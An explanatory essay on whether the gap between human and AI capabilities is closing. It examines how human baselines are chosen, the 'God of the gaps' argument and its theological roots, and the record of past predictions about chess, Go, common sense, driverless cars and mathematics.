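# Is the gap between human and AI capabilities fixed or shrinking? The evidence and the "God of the gaps" argument

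## What is the gap, and what is a "God of the gaps" argument about it?

Machines can now do many things that people once thought were beyond them, such as driving in city traffic. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers would struggle to do. They thought a driver responds to so many things at once that it was hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules. Driverless cars now make that turn routinely. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, estimates that over about 271 million driverless miles in five American areas up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

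Whether that closes the gap in driving depends on which driving conditions and which drivers are compared. Quartz (2026), reporting on slightly earlier figures, cited analysts' reservation that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Driving over a mountain pass in a snowstorm is a different task. The human average also includes miles that people drive drunk or half asleep, so a sober and careful driver would be a harder standard. The number of serious crashes is also small. A 95% reduction means 55 fewer crashes, or roughly 3 where the human rate predicts 58.

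A capability gap is the difference between how well AI systems and a specific group of humans can do a specific task. The group's measured performance is called the human baseline. The gap is only well defined if both the task and the group are specified.

Some people conclude from cases like driving that a few gaps will never close, while others expect larger AI systems to close all of them. Critics say that anyone who keeps a list of things machines cannot do just adds a new entry whenever a machine manages an old one. They often call this a "God of the gaps" argument, after the theological phrase for the habit of placing God wherever science has no explanation yet.

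### Which humans, which task, which tools

Suppose a test has 100 questions on tax law, and everyone takes it twice, once from memory and once with the tax code and a search tool. The scores below are invented.

| | From memory | With the tax code and search |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 30 | 50 |
| Median tax accountant | 80 | 92 |
| Best of 50 tax accountants | 95 | 98 |
| AI system | 85 | 90 |

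The AI is far ahead of the median adult in both columns and behind the best accountant in both. Against the median accountant, it leads by 5 points from memory and trails by 2 with the tax code open. Each of these is a correct answer to the question "is AI better than humans at tax law?", but none is much evidence of whether the AI could take a client's shoebox of receipts, call about any that are missing and file the return, which is what most people pay an accountant to do.

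Real tests have the same looseness. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles that are new to whoever attempts them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research comparing people with AI, reports that essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person, but only 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded. The human baseline could therefore be nearly 100% or 62%, and an AI that scored 80% would be well below the first figure but well above the second.

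Time limits matter as much. The same review cites a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The Stanford AI Index published those figures in 2025 and the agents are long out of date, but quoting only one of the two results would have been misleading even then.

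*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this sort of variety that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a set of tasks or a way of adding up abilities. That seems right about the phrase on its own, but it is less of a problem when researchers making a single comparison say whom they tested, on what, and with which resources.

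Researchers who specify which humans they compare AI with make quite different choices. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. They would then report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms. The threshold could be the median or, much higher, the 99th percentile. The sample's best score would be a stronger test still, but they note that it is hard to put an error margin on a maximum.

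*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment about what experiments to run, compares AI systems with the best human attempt on each task. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the topics of its tasks and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two of these experts then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the AI systems. An AI could fall short of the best human attempt and still do the work better than nearly everyone alive.

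A best-attempt baseline also rises with the number of attempts. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of two attempts would average 67 and the best of ten would average 91, even if nobody's skill changed.

Many tests come with much less information than this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 of them report a human baseline, and only one of those gives a time limit for the people who took the test. If a model "exceeds human performance" on one of the other 48, a reader can't tell whether the humans had ten seconds or ten minutes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what their qualifications were and what "expert" means. These requirements seem modest, but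 most claims about humans and AI would not meet them.

### Three questions that people run together

Let H be the set of all tasks on which some stated group of people still outperforms the best AI system. Let L be the list of abilities that people put forward, in books and arguments, as the ones that machines lack. Three questions then come apart:

1. Does a named gap close? That is, does a particular task leave H?
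2. Does H as a whole shrink?
3. Does L gain new entries as old ones drop out?

Waymo's record is good evidence on whether a named gap closes, but only for one version of one task. The size of H is much harder to measure because driving could count as one task or a thousand. Any claim that H is shrinking therefore needs a way to weight its tasks, for instance by the hours people spend on them or the wages people earn from them. H can also grow. New kinds of work appear, such as rescuing stranded robotaxis, a job nobody had in 2004, and people get better at old work when they get better tools.

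L is based on what people say, and it is a small and surely biased sample of H, since people list the abilities that impress them and leave out the ones they use without noticing. A new entry on L therefore doesn't show that H has grown. The ability may have been in H all along, and nobody mentioned it because nobody had thought of a machine attempting it. L can also change for other reasons, such as the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

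Many bad arguments confuse L with H. Some people argue that AI can now do everything on the list, so there is little left that only humans can do. This treats a few famous examples as if they were the whole set. Others argue that the gap is permanent because there is always something new that people do better. But L could stay the same length for decades while H shrank to almost nothing.

### Level and rate

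Level is how far AI is behind humans on a task now, and rate is how quickly AI is improving at it. If humans score h on a test, AI scores a, and AI gains r points a year, the level is h − a and the gap closes in (h − a)/r years, provided that h and r stay the same.

Suppose people score 90 on each of two tasks. On the first, AI scores 80 and gains 1 point a year, so it would match people in ten years. On the second, AI scores 20 but gains 30 points a year, so it would match them in a little over two years. AI would catch up first on the task where it is now much worse, but people arguing about AI often treat a low score as if it were a forecast.

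Housework is an example. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites the 2026 AI Index, which put robots' success rate on real chores at just 12%. That figure measures their performance at one point in time. Robots could fail at most household tasks and still be catching up fast, but finding out whether they are would take at least a second measurement on the same tasks.

Rates are also harder to interpret than levels. Most tests have a maximum score, and as leading systems approach it, their scores become too close to distinguish them, which researchers call benchmark saturation. If a system's score rises from 40 to 95 in one year and from 95 to 97 in the next, its progress may have slowed, or it may have had too few questions left to get right. The usual remedy is a harder test, on which the same system may score 15, so the gap looks larger even though the system has lost no ability. Human performance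 may also change, particularly where people have started to work with AI tools.

### How current models come to be, and why their abilities are uneven

Most of the systems in these arguments are large language models. Training begins by giving the model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, a passage of text and having it predict the next fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment a little more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a system that can continue almost any document, and doing that well requires a great deal of information about the documents' subjects.

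For years, developers improved such models mainly by scaling, which meant using more computation, more data and a larger model while keeping the basic method the same. Researchers found that prediction error falls in a regular way as those quantities grow, and called these patterns scaling laws. Developers have since added a further stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and reliably. Examples include writing a formal proof or code with tests. The model tries many solutions, the program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the ones that passed.

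People use, and most tests measure, a model together with its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because companies often don't disclose the parts and users never interact with the model on its own. They concede that the same model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, which they liken to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. And a test of memory for historical events no longer tests memory if the system can search the internet. They require, at a minimum, that the human participants get the same tools.

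They also want test questions that developers keep private, because a model trained on the answers may score well without having the ability.

This process produces abilities that are uneven by human standards, usually called "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, with no obvious border between them, so a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

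Some of the unevenness follows from the training. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that children meet fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen and that language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. One would expect a learner trained on that much text to know an extraordinary amount about whatever people write down and much less about what they seldom need to, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Reinforcement learning further favors tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as writing code, over tasks like writing a funeral speech. The way models receive text also plausibly explains their notorious spelling mistakes. Burnell and colleagues point out that text reaches a model already cut into fragments, not as individual letters, and that this loses information.

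Another explanation is that errors accumulate over long tasks. If a system has a constant 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, it finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people often do better than this calculation predicts because they monitor their own work and fix their mistakes, an ability psychologists call metacognition. The paper suggests, as a presumption, that weak metacognition in current models, along with several other missing abilities, underlies their jaggedness. This would at least explain how a system could outperform a person on each step of a job but do worse on the job as a whole.

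Calling AI abilities "uneven" takes human abilities as the norm. By a machine's standard, human abilities would look uneven too, since ordinary people cannot multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads, which a pocket calculator does instantly. Unevenness matters for measuring gaps because the usual inferences from one ability to another stop working. A person who can do graduate mathematics can almost certainly count the letters in a word, so an examiner need not check, but an AI system has to be tested on both. Burnell and colleagues therefore propose scoring AI systems separately on ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and comparing each score with the human sample. A system could then score in the 99th percentile on one faculty and below the median on another, and averaging the two would misrepresent both.

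### Where "God of the gaps" comes from

The theological phrase began as a complaint by believers about other believers. Henry Drummond, a Scottish evangelist who accepted evolution, made the complaint in *Involution*, the tenth chapter of *The Ascent of Man* (1894). He described "reverent minds" who searched nature and the books of science for gaps to fill with God, and who feared each new explanation. "As if God lived in gaps?" he wrote. Drummond thought that God worked through the whole of evolution, and that people who looked for exceptions to it had misunderstood both nature and God.

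Fifty years later the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, imprisoned by the Nazis, was reading a book on physics by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. He wrote to his friend Eberhard Bethge that the book had shown him how wrong it is to use God as a stop-gap for incomplete knowledge. *Science and Religion in the Theology of Dietrich Bonhoeffer* (Holder, 2009) dates the letter to 29 May 1944. Bonhoeffer reasoned that the frontiers of knowledge are bound to move outward, so a God who lives beyond them is always in retreat. He wanted people to find God in what they know. He also applied this to death, suffering and guilt, where he thought people were already finding answers without God. In an earlier letter he had said that he would rather speak of God at the centre of life than at its boundaries, and that it was better to keep silent about the boundaries.

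Charles Coulson, an Oxford mathematician and Methodist who published *Science and Christian Belief* in 1955, made the phrase "God of the gaps" famous. He observed that such gaps tend to shrink. In a 1958 lecture, which Holder quotes, he added that the right response to something scientifically unknown is to become better scientists. Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, had used the phrase in print in 1933, although Counterbalance's *God of the Gaps*, an online reference page, credits Coulson with coining it.

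Holder's main example of a gap that closed is the solar system. Isaac Newton could derive the paths of the planets from his laws of motion and gravity, but he could not explain why the system stayed stable, and he concluded that God was at work there. Pierre-Simon Laplace later explained the stability without God. Johannes Kepler, before Newton, had seen God in the mathematical laws he found in the heavens, so Laplace's discoveries could not threaten his view. Advocates of intelligent design now make a gap argument about the bacterial flagellum, a tiny rotating tail that they say could not have evolved. Holder defends arguments from nature to God, but he calls this one a disastrous strategy because biologists may well explain the flagellum.

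### Two criticisms, and how they carry over to AI

These texts contain two separate criticisms, which Drummond put in consecutive sentences. If God is left only with the gaps in human knowledge, he asked, "where shall we be when these gaps are filled up?" He then asked whether, if nobody ever fills the gaps, God is to be found only in the disorders of the world.

The worry about filled gaps is an inductive criticism. Scientists have explained many things that once seemed to need God, and the things still unexplained look broadly similar, so it is unwise to rest a belief on them. Many people think gap arguments are fallacious regardless of the history, because a lack of proof against a claim is not proof for it, although *In What Sense are God of the Gaps Arguments Fallacious or Legitimate?* notes that some disagree. The inductive criticism adds historical evidence, so its strength depends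 on how good that evidence is.

In his other sentence, Drummond makes a conceptual criticism that doesn't depend on whether past gaps have closed or future ones will. He thought even a gap that never closed would be the wrong place to look for God, because anyone who reserves a few special points for divine action unintentionally excludes God from everything in between. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz likewise objected to Newton's argument about the solar system because it made God a poor workman who had to keep correcting his own machine. Leibniz died more than thirty years before Laplace was born, so the gap was still open when he made this objection.

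Applied to AI, the inductive criticism is that people have named many abilities as beyond machines, machines have since acquired many of them, and so nobody should rely on the ones that remain. It concerns whether named gaps close and, in its more ambitious form, whether H shrinks. Its force depends on how many such claims people made, how many still stand, and whether the remaining abilities resemble those machines have acquired. Closing a gap also means something different for AI. Laplace closed one by explaining something, while Waymo closed one by building cars that can make the turn, which does not explain how human drivers make it.

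The conceptual criticism also applies to lists of what machines cannot do. On this view, people who want to know what it is to be human, or why human beings matter, will not find the answer in an ability that machines lack, even if machines never gain it. The writer L. M. Sacasas, in a passage that Walbert quotes, calls the mistaken approach a "human of the gaps" model. The objection closely parallels Drummond's reasoning, since anyone who defines humanity by what machines cannot do must treat whatever people and machines share as inessential, and that now includes arithmetic, chess and driving home from work.

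A person can accept either criticism and reject the other. Someone might be sure that no machine will ever write a great novel and still deny that novels are what make people matter. Someone else might expect every gap to close, still believe that human worth depends on those gaps, and conclude that human worth is shrinking.

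## Which abilities were said to be beyond machines, and what became of those claims?

Many old claims about what machines cannot do survive in print, so anyone can check how they turned out. "No machine will ever do this", "no machine built this way will do this" and "no machine does this yet" are different claims, but people who retell them tend to turn the last two into the first. The record should also include the mistakes of people who promised that machines would do things decades earlier than they actually did.

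### Lovelace on originality

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote in her *Notes by the Translator* that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow mathematical analysis, but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

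Lovelace thought the machine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form. In her Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, the famous passage follows a warning against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do.

The part about mathematical truths is testable, since a machine would refute it by finding one that nobody knew. A clear case came 153 years after Lovelace's note, in 1996, when the theorem-proving program EQP at Argonne National Laboratory ran for five weeks and proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra. The conjecture had eluded mathematicians for sixty years, according to Moravec (1998) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

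Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, not the computer that ran EQP. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have run any program that a later digital computer runs. Her claim was therefore wrong even about the engine, although Turing agreed that the evidence she had gave her no reason to doubt it.

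The claim about originating things is harder to judge because "knowing how to order it" can be read in two ways. EQP searched for a proof because its programmers ordered it to. If that counts as doing what it was told, no programmed machine can be a counterexample, because somebody always wrote the program. If the phrase means knowing how to do the thing oneself, EQP is already a counterexample, since its programmers didn't know a proof.

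### Turing's list

By 1950 people had named many things that they said machines would never do, and Turing listed a selection. It included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims.

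Turing thought most of these claims rested on an unconscious generalisation. A person sees thousands of machines, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also suggested that the familiar machines all had very little storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was rare.

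Machines can now clearly do some of the things on the list. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its own method of scoring positions as it played, beat a former Connecticut champion in the early 1960s, so machines were learning from experience in at least one sense within about a dozen years. Whether they can keep learning as people do is a separate question. Language models use words properly for pages at a time. Turing immediately rejected the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, observing that any machine that draws general conclusions from experience will sometimes draw false ones, as chatbots do.

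It is much less clear what would refute the claim that a machine cannot enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing suspected that many such claims were really about consciousness. His example was the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Machines now write sonnets on request, but there is no agreed way to check whether thoughts and emotions led them to do so. Turing proposed an oral examination, in which an examiner asks the machine why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Current models can hold such a conversation, but Jefferson could have replied that they were still only signalling feelings artificially, an objection that no sonnet could refute.

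### Forecasts that came far too early

The most famous optimist was Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes four predictions Simon made in 1957. He said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

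The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. The theorem prediction took 39 years if the conjecture that EQP proved counts as important, and longer if it doesn't. Psychologists do use computer models, but most of their theories never took that form. The music prediction was too vague to be proved wrong, because Simon didn't say which critics or how many.

Some people declared success early. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby announced that a geometry program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one of the first results proved in Euclidean geometry. Dreyfus found that Pappus had published the same proof around the year 300.

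Simon went further in 1965 and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, pairs this with Minsky's 1982 remark to a reporter that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

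Dreyfus thought these able people were so wrong because they saw an early success, assumed that more of the same work would achieve the rest, and did not notice that they had solved the easiest cases first. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already described this pattern in machine translation, where researchers quickly solved many problems and were left with a "few" that turned out to be very hard. Moravec, a roboticist, blamed the hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers, on tight budgets, went on using machines that ran about one million instructions per second. He estimated that the human brain's computing power was equivalent to 100 million times that.

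If Moravec is right, the pessimists of those decades had a version of the problem Turing described. They generalised from the machines they had seen, which hardly improved for thirty years.

### Chess

In his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described the state of computer chess at the time. He wrote that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a program by Simon and his colleagues in 1960, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He nevertheless has a reputation as the man who said computers couldn't play chess and then lost to one. *MacHack Attack*, an article on chess.com, repeats the popular version, in which he asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old.

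In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program played even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The game showed that a program could beat a weak human player, but it was a poor test of how good the program was. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), by a chess coach, rates him lower still, as "simply a beginner". Greenblatt also said Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player, according to CASTAC, an anthropology blog.

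Dreyfus also made a stronger claim, that digital computers by definition lack "ambiguity tolerance", his term for the human ability to leave a concept vague and sharpen it only as far as the situation requires. He argued that a chess program needs a definition of concepts such as "danger" to score positions. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and who has the initiative, but who has the initiative depends on which pieces are in danger. A programmer can break this circle arbitrarily, which makes the program's play crude, or try to include everything, in which case the program never finishes. By 1972 Dreyfus was writing that Mac Hack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", and that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers.

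Dreyfus thought that a machine that scored positions crudely would have to play crudely, which was a reasonable view of machines that could look only a few moves ahead.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a different forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. A program that could might come to exist, but it would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. He thought that play at that level would need the ability to step outside a system and look at it from above. The prediction was clear because a champion that could only play chess would refute it.

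IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves, using scoring rules that its builders had tuned with the help of grandmasters. In 1996 it won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who then won three and drew two. In May 1997 an improved version lost the first game, won the second, drew three and won the last. Kasparov had never before lost a competition match.

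The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed Hofstadter's book between the two matches, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, and already considered the forecast thoroughly disproved. He observed that Deep Blue could not have told anyone what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, since Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back and working out where the machine was weak. He added that this deeper point would hold even if a later program won.

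Deep Blue's win came 18 years after Hofstadter's forecast and 32 after Dreyfus's report. The program judged positions crudely compared with a grandmaster, but made up for it by searching enough moves. In a seldom-quoted passage from 1965, Dreyfus wrote that a chess player who could call on a machine to count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent, and for some years after 1997 such teams did beat the best programs.

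Hofstadter's larger change of mind came much later. In 2022 he published a set of absurd questions that had fooled the language model GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date in October 2016. GPT-4, released nine months later, correctly answered the questions that one reader tried. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* excerpts a 2023 interview in which he described the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic. The post adds that he had privately expressed similar worries since at least 2014.

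### Go and move 37

After Deep Blue, people who wanted a harder game pointed to Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn and a Go player about 250, so four half-moves can be played in about 1.5 million ways in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. It is also hard to write a rule that scores a Go position. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed it would take about ten years.

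It took less than two. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its developers first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players. They then improved it by having it play against itself, and trained a second network to estimate who was winning. The program used both networks to decide which lines of play to search, so nobody had to write the scoring rule that had seemed so hard.

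On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a move that commentators thought was a mistake. Its network had estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. The program's search led it to choose the move despite that estimate, and the move turned out to be good. Two games later, Lee won with a move that the network had rated about equally improbable.

Move 37 is better evidence of originality than EQP's proof in one respect, because there is an estimate of how unlikely a person was to think of it. The programmers also couldn't have told the program to play it, since none of them played Go nearly well enough. Whether it was "something really new" depends on what Turing's contemporaries meant by the phrase, which they never defined.

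### Common sense

Dreyfus's claims about common sense have generally aged better than his claims about chess. In 1965 he sorted intelligent activities into four areas. One covered solving riddles, recognizing distorted patterns, and translating ordinary language, all of which depend on unstated context. His table lists "None" as the kind of program that could handle this area.

For a long time, events supported Dreyfus. In 1966 an American government report found no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. Researchers trying to write programs that understood children's stories found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Minsky had hoped that common sense was a matter of cataloguing about ten million facts. Dreyfus argued that no catalogue would be enough, because common sense is mostly skill in dealing with things and people, and a person who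 knows how to do something need not be following any rules that could be written down. By 1992 he was calling AI built from facts and rules a dead end, though he granted that nobody had proved it impossible. In 2007, according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he said he figured he had won.

Programs later began to do the things in Dreyfus's table. By the late 2010s millions of people relied on machine translation every day, and language models now follow children's stories without difficulty. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that progress on these tasks must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype. The progress came instead from a different sort of program, a neural network that learns from examples and runs on digital computers. He was wrong about what digital computers could do, but largely right that nobody would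 achieve it by writing down facts and rules.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. Levesque and his colleagues, who included Ernest Davis, looked for sentences where counting which words tend to appear together wouldn't help, so that a machine would have to know something about trophies and suitcases.

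People get well over 90% of such questions right. At a public contest in 2016, with a $25,000 prize for reaching 90%, the best program managed 58%, not much better than guessing. In 2019, eight years after Levesque's proposal, a language model reached 90% after extra training on about 40,000 similar puzzles. Several of the test's designers, including Davis, later wrote that programs had passed it without showing common sense. If they are right, the test doesn't measure what they hoped it would.

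### Driverless cars, late and then early

People have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic about driverless cars. When Levy and Murnane wrote about the left turn in 2004, the evidence seemed to support them. That March, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best one covered just over seven miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a similar course. By 2010, Google was testing self-driving cars on Californian streets with a person ready to take over.

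Optimistic predictions about driverless cars also proved wrong. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within about five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened rides without a human driver to the public in October 2020, 16 years after Levy and Murnane's book and about three years after Brin's date. The service covered only a mapped part of the Phoenix area, while the promises had been about cars that could go anywhere.

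Levy and Murnane were mostly right that nobody could write down the rules for such a turn. The cars make it anyway, because their developers trained much of the software on recorded driving. Dreyfus's argument about common sense also went wrong in assuming that machines would need written rules.

### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In early 2022, the AI forecasters Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their disagreement about whether an AI system would win a gold medal under those conditions by 2025. Christiano, who expected steadier progress, put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%, so neither would have been very surprised if it hadn't happened.

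At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, within the time limit for human contestants.

In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous problems that, unlike Olympiad problems, had no known solutions. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

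The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. A good estimate of it is

Li(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt / ln t,

which gives about 29 for x = 100, where the true count is 25. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the error never exceeds some constant times √x · ln x. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis limits the error to about 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

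Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which all accepted it. No person has read the whole proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to write a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

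Alpöge says he guided the work by choosing where to look, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what an AI system would choose to work on or achieve without guidance, but strong evidence against the claim that a machine can only help people with what they already know, which was how Lovelace saw the engine's role. It is also the important new theorem Simon predicted, by any standard of importance, though it came 59 years after his deadline.

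### Refuted claims and untestable ones

The table lists the claims and forecasts that were specific enough to be proved right or wrong. The last column counts the years from when each claim was made.

| Claim or forecast | Made | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace: the engine cannot anticipate mathematical truths | 1843 | EQP proves an open conjecture, 1996 | 153 |
| Simon: a computer will be chess champion by 1967 | 1957 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 40 |
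| Simon: a computer will prove an important new theorem by 1967 | 1957 | 1996 at the earliest | 39 or more |
| Dreyfus: chess programs are near their limit | 1965 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 32 |
| Dreyfus: digital computers cannot translate ordinary language | 1965 | In everyday use by the late 2010s | about 50 |
| Minsky: AI substantially solved within a generation | 1967 | Not solved by 1997 | missed |
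| Hofstadter: no pure chess program will beat everyone | 1979 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 18 |
| Hut: Go may take a hundred years or more | 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 19 |
| Levy and Murnane: computers will struggle with left turns in traffic | 2004 | Driverless public rides, 2020 | 16 |
| Levesque: pronoun test will resist shortcuts | 2011 | A model scores 90%, 2019 | 8 |
| Brin: driverless cars for ordinary people in about five years | 2012 | Part of Phoenix, 2020 | 8 |
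| Christiano and Yudkowsky: Olympiad gold by 2025 is unlikely | 2022 | Gold-medal scores, 2025 | 3 |

Recent claims seem to have failed sooner, partly because a claim from 2011 can't have taken more than 15 years to fail by 2026 and the table leaves out recent claims that still stand. The table also can't be used to work out a failure rate, since people mostly remember a claim about machines when something has happened to it.

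Some claims have no possible entry in the third column, because no event would count as a machine first enjoying strawberries, feeling the emotions behind a sonnet, or originating something in a sense that excludes whatever its programmers set in motion. Nobody has said how to test these claims, so they haven't survived any tests. Some of them may still be true, but until someone makes them more precise, they are not evidence that machines have failed to acquire an ability or that they have acquired one.

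Among those who made definite claims, the pessimists repeatedly made the mistake of assuming that a machine would have to do the task in a way they could imagine. Hofstadter thought a chess champion would need a mind like a person's, and Levy and Murnane thought a programmer would need to write out the rules. The optimists usually made the mistake of assuming that the rest of a task would be as easy as the first cases.

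### Moravec's paradox and the rising water

Most of these people judged how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it is for people. In 1988 Moravec noticed that this was a bad guide. Computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

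His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, grasping and walking for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these abilities so good that people don't notice using them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. It feels hard because people are bad at it, so a machine needn't be very good to compete with them.

Ten years later Moravec illustrated this by picturing human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared improving computers to water slowly flooding the landscape. The water had covered the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by 1998. At the same rate, he wrote, it would cover the peaks within another half century, so by about 2048.

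Moravec estimated the speed of the flood from hardware. The retina seems to make about ten million detections of edges or motion a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. A $1,600 graphics card from 2022 performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is close for a forecast made 24 years earlier, though those operations aren't quite the same as his instructions.

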